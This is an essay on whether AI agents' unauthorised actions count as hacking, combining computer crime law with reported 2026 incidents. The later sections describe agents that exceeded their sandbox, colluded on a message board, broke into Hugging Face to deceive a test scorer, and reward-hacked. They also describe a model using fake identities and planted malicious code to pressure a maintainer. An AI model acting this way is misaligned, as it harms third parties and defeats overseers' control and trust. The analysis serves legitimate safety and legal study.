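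The government argued that the department's rule about purposes should help determine whether access was authorized. Barrett replied that this would make millions of people criminals for reading the news or sending personal emails at work. It would also make guilt depend on how an employer worded its rule. The same search would be a federal crime if a police department banned using the database for private purposes, but not if it banned using information from the database for private purposes.

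Barrett was interpreting a statute, and she conceded that the government might have had a point if the ordinary meaning of "exceeds authorized access" were the only guide. But one of her examples is relevant to what "hacking" means. She wrote that the law does not excuse "hacking into an electronic personnel file" just because the hacker could have walked down the hall for a paper copy. This hacker may be an employee with a valid login who is entitled to know what the file contains. Barrett still considers it hacking because the employee is not allowed to access the electronic file.

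In its eighth footnote, the Court left open whether only "technological (or 'code-based') limitations" can close a gate, or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" can too. Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found this confusing because the ruling seemed to him to have settled the question. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, was also puzzled. His best reading was that the Court had established that the law is about closed gates and had left lower courts to work out which barriers are strong enough to count. The next footnote links authorisation to authentication, which he took as some support for his own test. EFF, which campaigns for civil liberties online, concluded that the Court had neither adopted nor rejected a requirement for technical barriers. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes continuing uncertainty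 about whether terms of service, or a letter like the one Craigslist sent, can close a gate, but predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly.

The footnote is less puzzling if we distinguish two kinds of policy. Van Buren's department restricted the reasons for which he could open records that were otherwise available to him, and the Court held that such a rule does not put the records off limits. A rule about which records a person may open or change is more like a gate, even if no code enforces it. The Court did not need to consider this second kind of rule, which is the kind that matters at the gym.

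### Three people the system let in

Andrew Auernheimer's case is the best known in which someone went to prison for collecting information that a website provided. AT&T sold data plans for Apple's first iPad. To save customers typing, its servers read the 19- or 20-digit serial number of an iPad's SIM card when the iPad opened the login page, then filled in the owner's email address. Chagares (2014), in *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer*, describes how Daniel Spitler got the same page by making his browser identify itself as an iPad's and putting a SIM number into the web address. When he changed one digit, another customer's email address appeared. He wrote a program to repeat this automatically, and Auernheimer helped him refine it. In four days in June 2010 they collected 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave the list to a reporter at the news site Gawker.

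A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer, and the court sentenced him to 41 months. In 2014 the appeals court threw out the conviction because New Jersey was the wrong place to try him, so it never decided whether he had lacked authorisation under the CFAA. It did note that New Jersey's computer crime law requires getting past a code- or password-based barrier, and that the trial had produced no evidence of this. It said the program had collected information that AT&T "unintentionally published". The ABA Journal still called him a hacker when it reported his release under the headline *3rd Circuit frees email hacker 'weev'* (his online nickname).

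On the code-based account he was not one, unless checking that a browser identifies itself as an iPad counts as a barrier, and any browser can be set to pass that check. The norm-based account is more open to dispute. Prosecutors compared the website to a home, which strangers may not enter even if the front door is unlocked. The defense, which included Kerr, compared it to a public space. Kerr argues that anyone who puts information on the open web takes the risk that people will find it, and that a hard-to-guess address is still public. That view sensibly protects people who type in web addresses, but it is somewhat unfair to the iPad owners, who had not published anything themselves.

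The Missouri case is easier. In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, looked at the source code of a state web page that let the public check teachers' credentials. Source code is the text a browser uses to build a page, and browsers will display it on request. This code contained teachers' Social Security numbers, which were encoded but not encrypted, so anyone could decode them. The newspaper told the state and held its story until the state had removed the page. Governor Mike Parson still called the reporter a hacker and said the state would seek to prosecute. In February 2022 the county prosecutor declined to bring charges, although he thought one could argue that someone had broken the law.

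Parson's word fits neither account. There was no barrier, and the state's server had already sent the numbers to the reporter's computer, as it did for other visitors who looked up a teacher. The numbers were private, but Parson treated receiving them as if it were entering a private space.

The third man, Sammy Azdoufal, had no interest in anyone else's data. News outlets reported in February 2026 that he had wanted to steer his robot vacuum, made by the Chinese company DJI, with a game controller. An AI coding tool helped him work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and he connected using his own vacuum's credentials. About 7,000 vacuums in other people's homes also responded, and he could have looked through their cameras, because the servers had checked that he was a genuine customer but not which vacuum was his. Headlines called it an accidental hack. DJI fixed the flaw,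 and no charges against him have been reported.

The two accounts imply opposite answers here. The software let Azdoufal in without his forcing anything, so on the code-based account he had permission to look into some 7,000 homes. That can't be right, because nobody thinks buying a vacuum cleaner entitles them to use everyone else's, and each machine's credentials exist to connect one owner to one vacuum. On the norm-based account he had no permission, and the accident affects only how much he is to blame for the first contact. The code-based account is most attractive when an owner publishes something and later regrets it, and much less so when the person exposed is a third party who had no say in the code.

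### The gym's missing check

Bird's gym is most like the vacuum case, because the booking system identified the account sending a cancellation but didn't check whether the booking belonged to that account. Security specialists call this common fault broken object-level authorisation.

On the code-based account, the agent had permission to cancel because no check prevented it. A supporter could add that the programmers wrote checks for booking a class and joining a waitlist, so they knew how to forbid actions and didn't forbid this one.

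The two checks are better evidence for the opposite conclusion. It is hard to see why a gym would stop members from booking for one another but willingly let them cancel one another's classes. More likely, somebody forgot to block the cancellations. The refusals therefore indicate what the gym's rule was, whether the agent ran into them before or after the cancellation. The timing affects what the agent knew, which is a separate condition.

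The booking also belonged to a stranger, which would count against permission even if the system had contained no checks. People on a waitlist understand that those who joined earlier go first, and a member who found a button for deleting the person ahead would not suppose that the gym meant them to use it. Kerr's authentication test, which is meant to be narrow, very probably gives the same result. The system required members to log in, and Bird's login established a right to Bird's own bookings. Kerr also counts using a command contrary to its intended function as unauthorised when it gets someone past authentication, and the cancel command was surely meant for members to cancel their own places.

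The early bookings are harder to call access without permission. Bird was a member entitled to book classes, and the limit on booking ahead apparently existed only on the website, which makes it more like the newspaper paywall than a locked door. Under Kerr's test, it would very likely count as a speed bump, and the gym's remedy would be to cancel the bookings or close the account. So the agent may have acted without permission when it removed the stranger, but only broken a house rule when it booked early. Axios wrote that the agent "went further" when it removed the stranger, but called the whole episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

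A system can be hacked even if it has no security, just as a burglar who finds the door unlocked has still been in the house. One forum joke about the case was that the agent can't have hacked the security if there was none. That is literally true, but the agent is supposed to have hacked the booking system, which did have some security, since it required a login and refused two kinds of request. The joke does have some legal basis. Under a statute like New Jersey's, which requires a barrier in the code, a defense lawyer could seriously make much the same argument. As a general account of hacking, though, it has the unpleasant consequence that nobody could hack the people whose data a company protects worst.

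### Permission from the owner and permission from the user

Bird's permission and the gym's are separate things, and an agent can have either one without the other.

Kerr, writing about people rather than AI systems, describes giving his assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments. He thinks she had the same right to use the account as he did because she was acting for him. He contrasts her with Brian Rich, who paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for a password to LendingTree's website and used it for his own business. The employee had agreed to this but LendingTree had not, and Kerr thinks Rich had no more right to use the site than someone who had stolen the password. If account holders could pass on access to anyone they liked, a website's owner could not decide whom to admit.

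For the same reason, Bird could not have authorised the cancellation himself. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review and approve what agents do, particularly when they deal with other companies' services. This is good advice, and Bird might well have stopped the cancellation if the agent had asked him, but his approval would not have counted as the gym's permission.

In the opposite case, the agent might have cancelled one of Bird's own classes because it clashed with something in his calendar. The gym lets members cancel their bookings, so it would have no complaint, but Bird might have a serious one. "Disobeyed" or "overstepped" would describe this better than "hacked the gym". Kerr's reasoning implies a limit, though, because a person who borrows a password loses any right to be in the system when they stop acting for the account holder. An agent that misjudges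 what its user wants is still, in a loose sense, working for him. But if an outsider had tricked it into using Bird's account for the outsider's benefit, it would be in Rich's position.

A gym might also ban AI agents in its terms. Kerr argues that an automated request is still a request from the person using the software, and that breaking a site's terms gives the owner a reason to close an account but doesn't make the visit a trespass. On that view, Bird's agent would keep its permission to make ordinary bookings until the gym closed his account. Many companies would disagree, and the footnote in *Van Buren* leaves open whether a site's terms can limit access in this way.

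According to The Next Web, Graham Barlow of TechRadar now ends his instructions to agents by telling them to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask him before doing anything irreversible. These instructions cover both kinds of permission. Asking first protects Barlow, while the limit to an ordinary user's options protects the gym and the people in its queue. Barlow's approval could not replace that limit.

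## What computer crime law says about intent

Prosecutors usually have to prove a state of mind (mens rea) as well as an unauthorised act to convict someone of a computer crime. The basic offences in American, British and Australian law require intent to act, and the British and Australian ones also require the offender to know that the act is unauthorised. Only the more serious or specialised offences require anything like intent to harm, and some of those require an intent narrower than malice.

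### The American tiers

The CFAA, sometimes described as an anti-hacking law, covers more than hacking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. The official text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, sets out seven types of offence. The broadest applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", or goes beyond the access they have, and gets information from a protected computer by doing so. In practice, almost any computer on the internet is protected. Guilt does not depend on the offender's reasons. This was already true of some offences in the original 1984 law, which made it a misdemeanor to trespass into a government computer, according to a manual from the US Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section.

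The text is less clear about whether a person must know she lacks permission. "Intentionally" applies to "accesses", but it may or may not also apply to "without authorization". If it does, someone who honestly believes she has permission commits no offense. The drafting history favors this reading. When Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, a Senate committee explained that the change was aimed at people who clearly meant to enter other people's files without authorization, not those who entered them by accident.

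Three further tiers concern damage:

- **Intentional damage.** The offender knowingly sends a program or command and intentionally causes damage without authorisation.
- **Reckless damage.** The offender intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Recklessness means going ahead despite awareness of an unjustified risk.
- **Any damage.** The offender intentionally gets in without authorisation and causes damage and loss. The prosecution does not have to prove any state of mind about the damage.

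Even intentional damage does not strictly require malice, because the statute defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data", a program or a system. Suppose an employee deletes a file she is not allowed to touch because she thinks the company would be better off without it. She intends damage in this sense but doesn't wish anybody ill.

The offences that come closest to requiring intent to harm are computer fraud, which requires intent to defraud, and extortion, such as threatening to damage a computer unless its owner pays. Fraudsters and extortionists intend to gain by causing someone else a loss. But the statute requires that intent because these offences are forms of fraud and extortion, which would require much the same intent if committed by post.

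### Knowledge in the British and Australian offences

Lawtons' *What is the Computer Misuse Act?* traces Britain's 1990 Act to the case of two hackers who got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox in 1984. Cyber Choices' *Hacking it Legal*, a leaflet for young people, reports that they said they were not after money and only wanted to show that they could do it. Prosecutors had no computer crime law to use, so they charged the pair with forgery, and the convictions were overturned on appeal. If the Act had required malice, it might well not have covered what they did.

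Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows this at the time. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is. "Access" includes altering or erasing data, so cancelling a booking could qualify. The offence applies even if the attempt fails or the data is unprotected.

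Section 3 carries up to ten years in prison, compared with two for section 1. It covers people who knowingly do something unauthorised to a computer and either intend to impair it or are reckless about whether they will. Impairment includes hindering access to data, even temporarily, and making data less reliable. A reckless person can therefore be guilty even if they hope that no harm will result.

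Australia's Criminal Code has a similar pair of offences. One of them, section 478.1, makes it a crime to intentionally cause access to, or modification of, *restricted data* while knowing that this is unauthorised. Restricted data is data on a computer where an access control system limits access to it. The maximum sentence is two years. A Parliament of Australia summary labels this offence "Hacking password protected data", a rare official use of "hacking" for an offence that requires knowledge but not malice.

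Section 477.2 applies to a person who modifies data, knows that the modification is unauthorised, and is reckless about whether it impairs access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation. The maximum sentence is ten years. The prosecution need not prove that any impairment happened. Unlike the less serious offence, section 477.2 is not limited to restricted data.

In both Australian offences, "unauthorised" means the person is not entitled to cause the access or modification. The Parliament of Australia's *Cybercrime Act 2001* (2001) added that an ulterior purpose alone does not make an act unauthorised, much as the US Supreme Court later decided in *Van Buren*. The definition also has no exception for someone who acts without permission but with a good motive.

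### The international minimum

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, sets a minimum that countries may add to. Article 2 requires them to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". A country may also require, for instance, that the offender got past security measures or acted "with the intent of obtaining computer data or other dishonest intent". Australia's basic offence is limited to restricted data, which resembles the first option. The basic British, Australian and American offences do not require dishonesty.

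Dishonest intent also differs from intent to harm. Someone who secretly reads a colleague's salary record may be acting dishonestly without wanting to hurt anyone. The treaty therefore does not support the idea that malice is part of the ordinary meaning of illegal access, though it shows that governments disagreed about whether unauthorized access alone should be enough for a crime.

| Offence | Intent to act | Knowledge of lack of permission | Recklessness | Intent to harm |
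|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, obtaining information | Yes | Unclear from the text | No | No |
| US, intentional damage | Yes | Unclear from the text | No | Only intent to impair data or a system |
| US, reckless damage | Yes | Unclear from the text | Yes, about damage | No |
| US, any damage | Yes | Unclear from the text | No | No |
| US, computer fraud | Yes | Unclear from the text | No | Intent to defraud |
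| US, extortion | Yes | No | No | Intent to extort |
| UK, section 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK, section 3 | Yes | Yes | Enough, about impairment | No, though intent to impair also qualifies |
| Australia, section 478.1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Australia, section 477.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, about impairment | No |
| Budapest Convention, Article 2 | Yes | Not stated separately | No | No, but countries may require dishonest intent |

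### Morris and Cuthbert

Morris did not want his 1988 program to damage anything. He designed it to spread without drawing attention or taking up much of a computer's time. When it reached a computer, it checked whether a copy was already running. Morris worried that administrators would block the program by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself one time in seven even when the check found one. He badly underestimated how often the same computers would receive it, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centers slowed down or crashed. With a friend's help, he tried to send out anonymous instructions for stopping the program, but the network was too clogged for the message to get through in time.

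In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The statute then covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. The appeals court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, partly because the 1984 version had required a state of mind for both the access and what followed, while the 1986 version required one only for the access. Because Morris had meant to get into computers he had no right to use, his miscalculation about the consequences was no defense.

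Congress has since rewritten the provision as the three damage tiers. Under the rule in *Morris*, which Congress kept, someone who intends only to get in and does not recklessly cause damage is still guilty if damage and loss follow. The maximum sentence for a first offence is now one year in prison, down from the five Morris faced.

Daniel Cuthbert, a British security consultant, caused much less trouble. On the last day of 2004 he gave £30 through a website collecting for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. No confirmation page appeared, and he later said he had feared the site was a fake set up to steal card details. To check, he tried directory traversal, which means adding characters to a web address to try to reach the folders above a server's public folder. This set off an alarm at the company running the site. In October 2005 a London court convicted him under section 1 of the Computer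 Misuse Act. The judge expressed regret, fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs.

Cuthbert's conviction illustrates how little section 1 requires, although it is not a precedent because magistrates' courts do not bind other courts. A well-meaning person who sends a single unauthorised request to see how a system responds can be guilty even if he gets nothing from it. Cuthbert's conduct is closer to the gym case than Morris's program is, because Bird's agent also described its actions as a test.

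### How motive affects the penalty

Motive is mostly irrelevant to guilt for these offences, but it can greatly affect the penalty. Under the CFAA, obtaining information without authorisation carries up to one year in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to five years if the offender did it for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or civil wrong. It also rises to five years if the information is worth more than $5,000, whatever the motive.

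Britain and Australia each have a separate offence for breaking into a computer to commit a serious crime. In Britain, that intent raises the maximum sentence from two years to five. In Australia, the maximum is the same as for the crime the offender intended. Someone who breaks in to commit fraud may therefore face a much longer sentence than someone who sends the computer the same commands to show off.

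Judges can also take motive into account within these limits. Cuthbert could have gone to prison for six months under the law at the time. Morris got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine, but no prison time.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the findings mainly to make that kind of system, or the people who use it, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from a system's owner does not qualify, even if he calls it research. The policy also tells prosecutors to charge unauthorised access only if the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. In practice, this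 largely settles what the statute leaves unclear about the defendant's knowledge.

Cuthbert's test might well have qualified, but the policy only guides federal prosecutors and does not change the offence. The department would have had little reason to tell prosecutors not to charge good-faith research if the offence already excluded it. State prosecutors can still bring charges under their own laws, and the CFAA lets some victims sue for damage or loss.

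### If a person had cancelled the booking

Suppose Bird had hired a human assistant, given her his login, and asked her to get him into classes. Suppose she sent the booking system the same requests as the agent did, and sent him the same messages afterward. The gym was in Melbourne, so this section starts with the Australian offences.

Section 478.1 requires an unauthorised modification, and the Code's definition of modification includes removing data. Taking the stranger off the waitlist removed data, and neither the gym nor the stranger had agreed to it. It is harder to say whether the waitlist was restricted data. Her lawyer would argue that the access control system did not restrict cancellations, since any logged-in member could make them. A prosecutor would reply that the definition requires only that a system restrict access to the data, not that every route to it be secure. The login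 and the refused requests are evidence of such a system. Information Age described the software as lacking "adequate" authorisation checks, which does not mean it had none. The prosecutor's reading seems better, because otherwise the offence would not protect data whenever its security had a flaw, but her lawyer would still have a real argument.

The assistant must also have intended to cause the modification. A court would probably find that she did, because she chose a real booking and sent a real request to cancel it, unless she had a good reason to expect the system to refuse. She could say that she was only testing, and a person who is sure that a request will fail doesn't really intend it to succeed. But a person can test something and still intend the result, as someone who tries a door handle to find out whether the door is locked usually means to open it if she can.

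The offence also requires that she knew the modification was unauthorised. Her message refers to "cancelling other people's reservations", so she knew the place was not Bird's. If she cancelled it after the software had refused to let her book for other members, the refusals would be good evidence that she knew she wasn't allowed to cancel for them either. Even without that evidence, a court could infer that she knew, because most adults know they may not remove a stranger from a queue. But she would not be guilty if she honestly believed the gym let members tidy up its waitlist, however foolish that belief was.

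Section 477.2 applies whether or not the data is restricted. It requires the same knowledge, along with recklessness about impairing data. She deleted an entry from a list that exists to record who is waiting and in what order, without finding out whether she could put it back. It would be hard for her to deny that she saw a risk to the list's reliability. The promise to try a "dry-run approach" next time would not help her, since it suggests that she could have looked for the flaw without taking that risk. If a court accepted that she knew she had no permission, it could quite plausibly convict her of the more serious offence. Few prosecutors would want to charge a ten-year offence over a place in a pilates class, even if they could prove it.

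The case would be simpler under British law, because section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers erasing data and doesn't require the data to be restricted. The dispute would be about her intent and knowledge. Prosecutors could also use section 3 if she was reckless about hindering the stranger's access to the booking or making the list unreliable.

Of the offenses in the US statute on govinfo, intentional damage fits best. The assistant knowingly sent a command, and removing the entry impaired the integrity of the gym's data. The other two damage tiers fit badly because they require access "without authorization" and do not mention exceeding authorized access, and she was using an account that Bird was entitled to let her use. The 2022 policy probably would not protect her. Her email disclosing the flaw counts in her favor, but she was also trying to get Bird into a class, and a test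 on a stranger's actual booking was not designed to avoid harm.

The early bookings would make a much weaker case. Adding a booking also counts as modifying data in Australia, and the Australian Signals Directorate described the bookings as "beyond the permitted timeframe". But the limit was found only on the website, so even if it was binding, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she knew it was.

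None of these offences would require the court to decide whether she removed the stranger to benefit Bird or only to test the software. The order of events at the gym, which is unsettled, would matter to what she knew and perhaps to her sentence. It would also matter to guilt in a country that requires dishonest intent, as the Budapest Convention allows, because removing a stranger to take the place is much easier to call dishonest than a careless test is.

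### Offences that only persons can commit

The results for the assistant do not automatically apply to the agent. The British and Australian offences apply to "a person", and the American statute begins with "Whoever". The CFAA's definition of a person covers individuals, firms, corporations, schools and governments, and ends with any "legal or other entity". Courts usually interpret a catch-all phrase in line with the examples before it, and these are all human beings or organisations, so "other entity" probably does not include software.

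In September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a web portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie cited the restricted-data offence as an example of a relevant law, though he could not tell whether anyone had broken it. He called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind" because an agent has no legal personality, "so it cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". Prosecutors would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required state of mind, which he expected to be very difficult if the agent did something its operator had neither directed nor foreseen.

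Hattie's point is about legal status and would hold even for an agent that fully understood what it was doing, so it is not evidence about what any agent knows or intends. Similarly, the comparison with a human assistant helps show what the offences require, but it cannot show that software can commit them.

Merriam-Webster defines hacking as illegal access. By that definition, the agent in the Medicare portal hacked it only if somebody at OpenAI had the state of mind that the law requires. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". Information Age called the incident a hack before anyone had established whether a crime had occurred.

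## What the agents appear to have known

The only evidence of what Bird's agent understood is a few messages it sent him. There is far more evidence about some other agents, which attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The organisations running those tests kept the agents' written reasoning (or chain of thought), which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action.

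### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but many got online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence linking the intrusion to its own agents.

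The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them. It sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. OpenAI paid METR no fee, but METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

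The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without OpenAI's approval. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the research model.

Most of this activity began with tasks that the agents could not do. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out what the flags must be. But their instructions allowed only the specified flaw, and they believed that the program scoring the test would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in any other way. They therefore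 looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds of them broke into another company's systems partly to learn how. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

The agents' mistake about the scorer is evidence that they knew the people running the test did not want their method used. They expected to be disqualified for using it and looked for ways to hide it.

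### What the agents wrote about permission

METR used AI models to search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that they understood this, and METR found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

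"Out of scope" describes what the testers allowed, not what Hugging Face allowed. A few transcripts also contain evidence of what the agents thought Hugging Face allowed. One agent recognised "a massive real HF security breach artifact" and told itself not to use the secrets in it. Another submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. The agent would have had little reason to disguise the code if it had thought Hugging Face would welcome it.

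The agents may have believed they had permission from one another. They gave out assignments on the board and vetoed each other's plans, and some treated the board as an authority. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain settings. An agent that sincerely thought the board's approval was enough might not have known it was doing anything forbidden. But the agent that mentioned its peers had already acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. It treated their participation as a reason to go ahead anyway, rather than as permission.

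The behavior of the few agents that held back is also evidence of what the agents knew. One declined to join because, in METR's paraphrase, it considered another agent's uploads "malicious activity". Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided against it on ethical grounds, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from an account the agents had broken into. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third obeyed.

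These cases show that the models could tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable and sometimes acted on the difference, strange as it is for agents in the middle of a hacking campaign to object to an email. METR found that they rarely did so. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials, and another that it had no user to notify.

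### Why they joined

METR had AI models label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The models labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. They judged the main motive to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. METR's list of motives does not include damaging Hugging Face, but the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

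OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. It says the agents were trying to cheat by finding answers online, and classes this as reward hacking. It calls their actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of trying to solve the test. The two accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find, but in both, the agents did not set out to hurt Hugging Face.

OpenAI's wording leaves open what the agents knew. The actions were unintended in the sense that OpenAI had not planned for its models to attack anyone. "Byproduct" is slightly misleading, since the agents deliberately broke into Hugging Face, thinking it held something they needed. OpenAI's report describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the test's graders.

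The report also describes how training encouraged this behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. The models may therefore have learned that breaking a rule is often rewarded, which is compatible with knowing the rule.

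OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that a model attacked out-of-scope infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products, which encourage staying within bounds. This suggests that the models can recognise the bounds when something prompts them to, but OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed.

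### Nineteen actions in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar behavior in its own tests in late July. The main uncertainty in those tests is whether the agent knew the people it was targeting were real.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of an exercise that involved breaking into a simulated network. The actions came from ten runs, and most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs.

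In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent strangers messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, and it planted instructions where other AI systems might follow them. The count also includes milder conduct, such as an agent leaving public notes inviting other agents on the same exercise to cooperate. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

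AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its intended scope. Both facts make it harder to infer that the agent knew its actions were forbidden. But they are a weak excuse for inventing people to deceive a maintainer, and the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

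When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It evidently expected the maintainer to object if he understood what it was doing, but it could have expected the same of a simulated maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real", though the agent apparently still thought the developers were part of the exercise. In August AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

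### Replaying the attack

In October AISI published experiments that addressed this uncertainty. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5 into simulated copies of the original exercise and separately asked it about the exercise's scope. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though these were most prominent in Mythos 5.

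If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved, it should have held back when it could recognise that real people would be harmed. It often attacked anyway, which suggests that its talk of simulation was more an excuse than a reason. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

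This reading has two problems. First, the replays were simulations, so the model was right when it wrote that its targets were simulated, even if its reasons were bad. Second, the separate questions show that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked about it, but not that it had the harm in mind when it attacked.

### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic published its own assessment of the British incident on the same day. It called the agent's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The agent knew the identities were false, since it had made them up. It is less clear whether it knew it was using them on a real person.

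By then, Anthropic had already corrected its account of similar incidents in its own tests. In July it disclosed that Claude models had got into other organisations' systems in three cases, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, but also "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

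The three cases it examined in depth differ in what the models seem to have known:

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran the model from various points in the transcript after changing the evidence in front of it. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
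- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
- **An internal research model** tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. In most reruns it carried on attacking, so the stop may have been luck.

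Opus 4.7 is the best example of an agent that was honestly mistaken about permission, though it rarely questioned its assumption. That excuse is less convincing for Mythos 5, because fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when shown the same outputs without the preceding history.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and "recklessness", meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. In law, recklessness also requires awareness of the risk. Mythos 5 came close to such awareness when it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Opus 4.7's failure to check whether it had permission looks more like carelessness.

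In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was, so their rate against real targets could be lower. They may also be better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

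### How far to trust the records

All these findings depend heavily on written reasoning, which may omit or misstate the reasons for an action. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also found weak evidence in the model's internal activity that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

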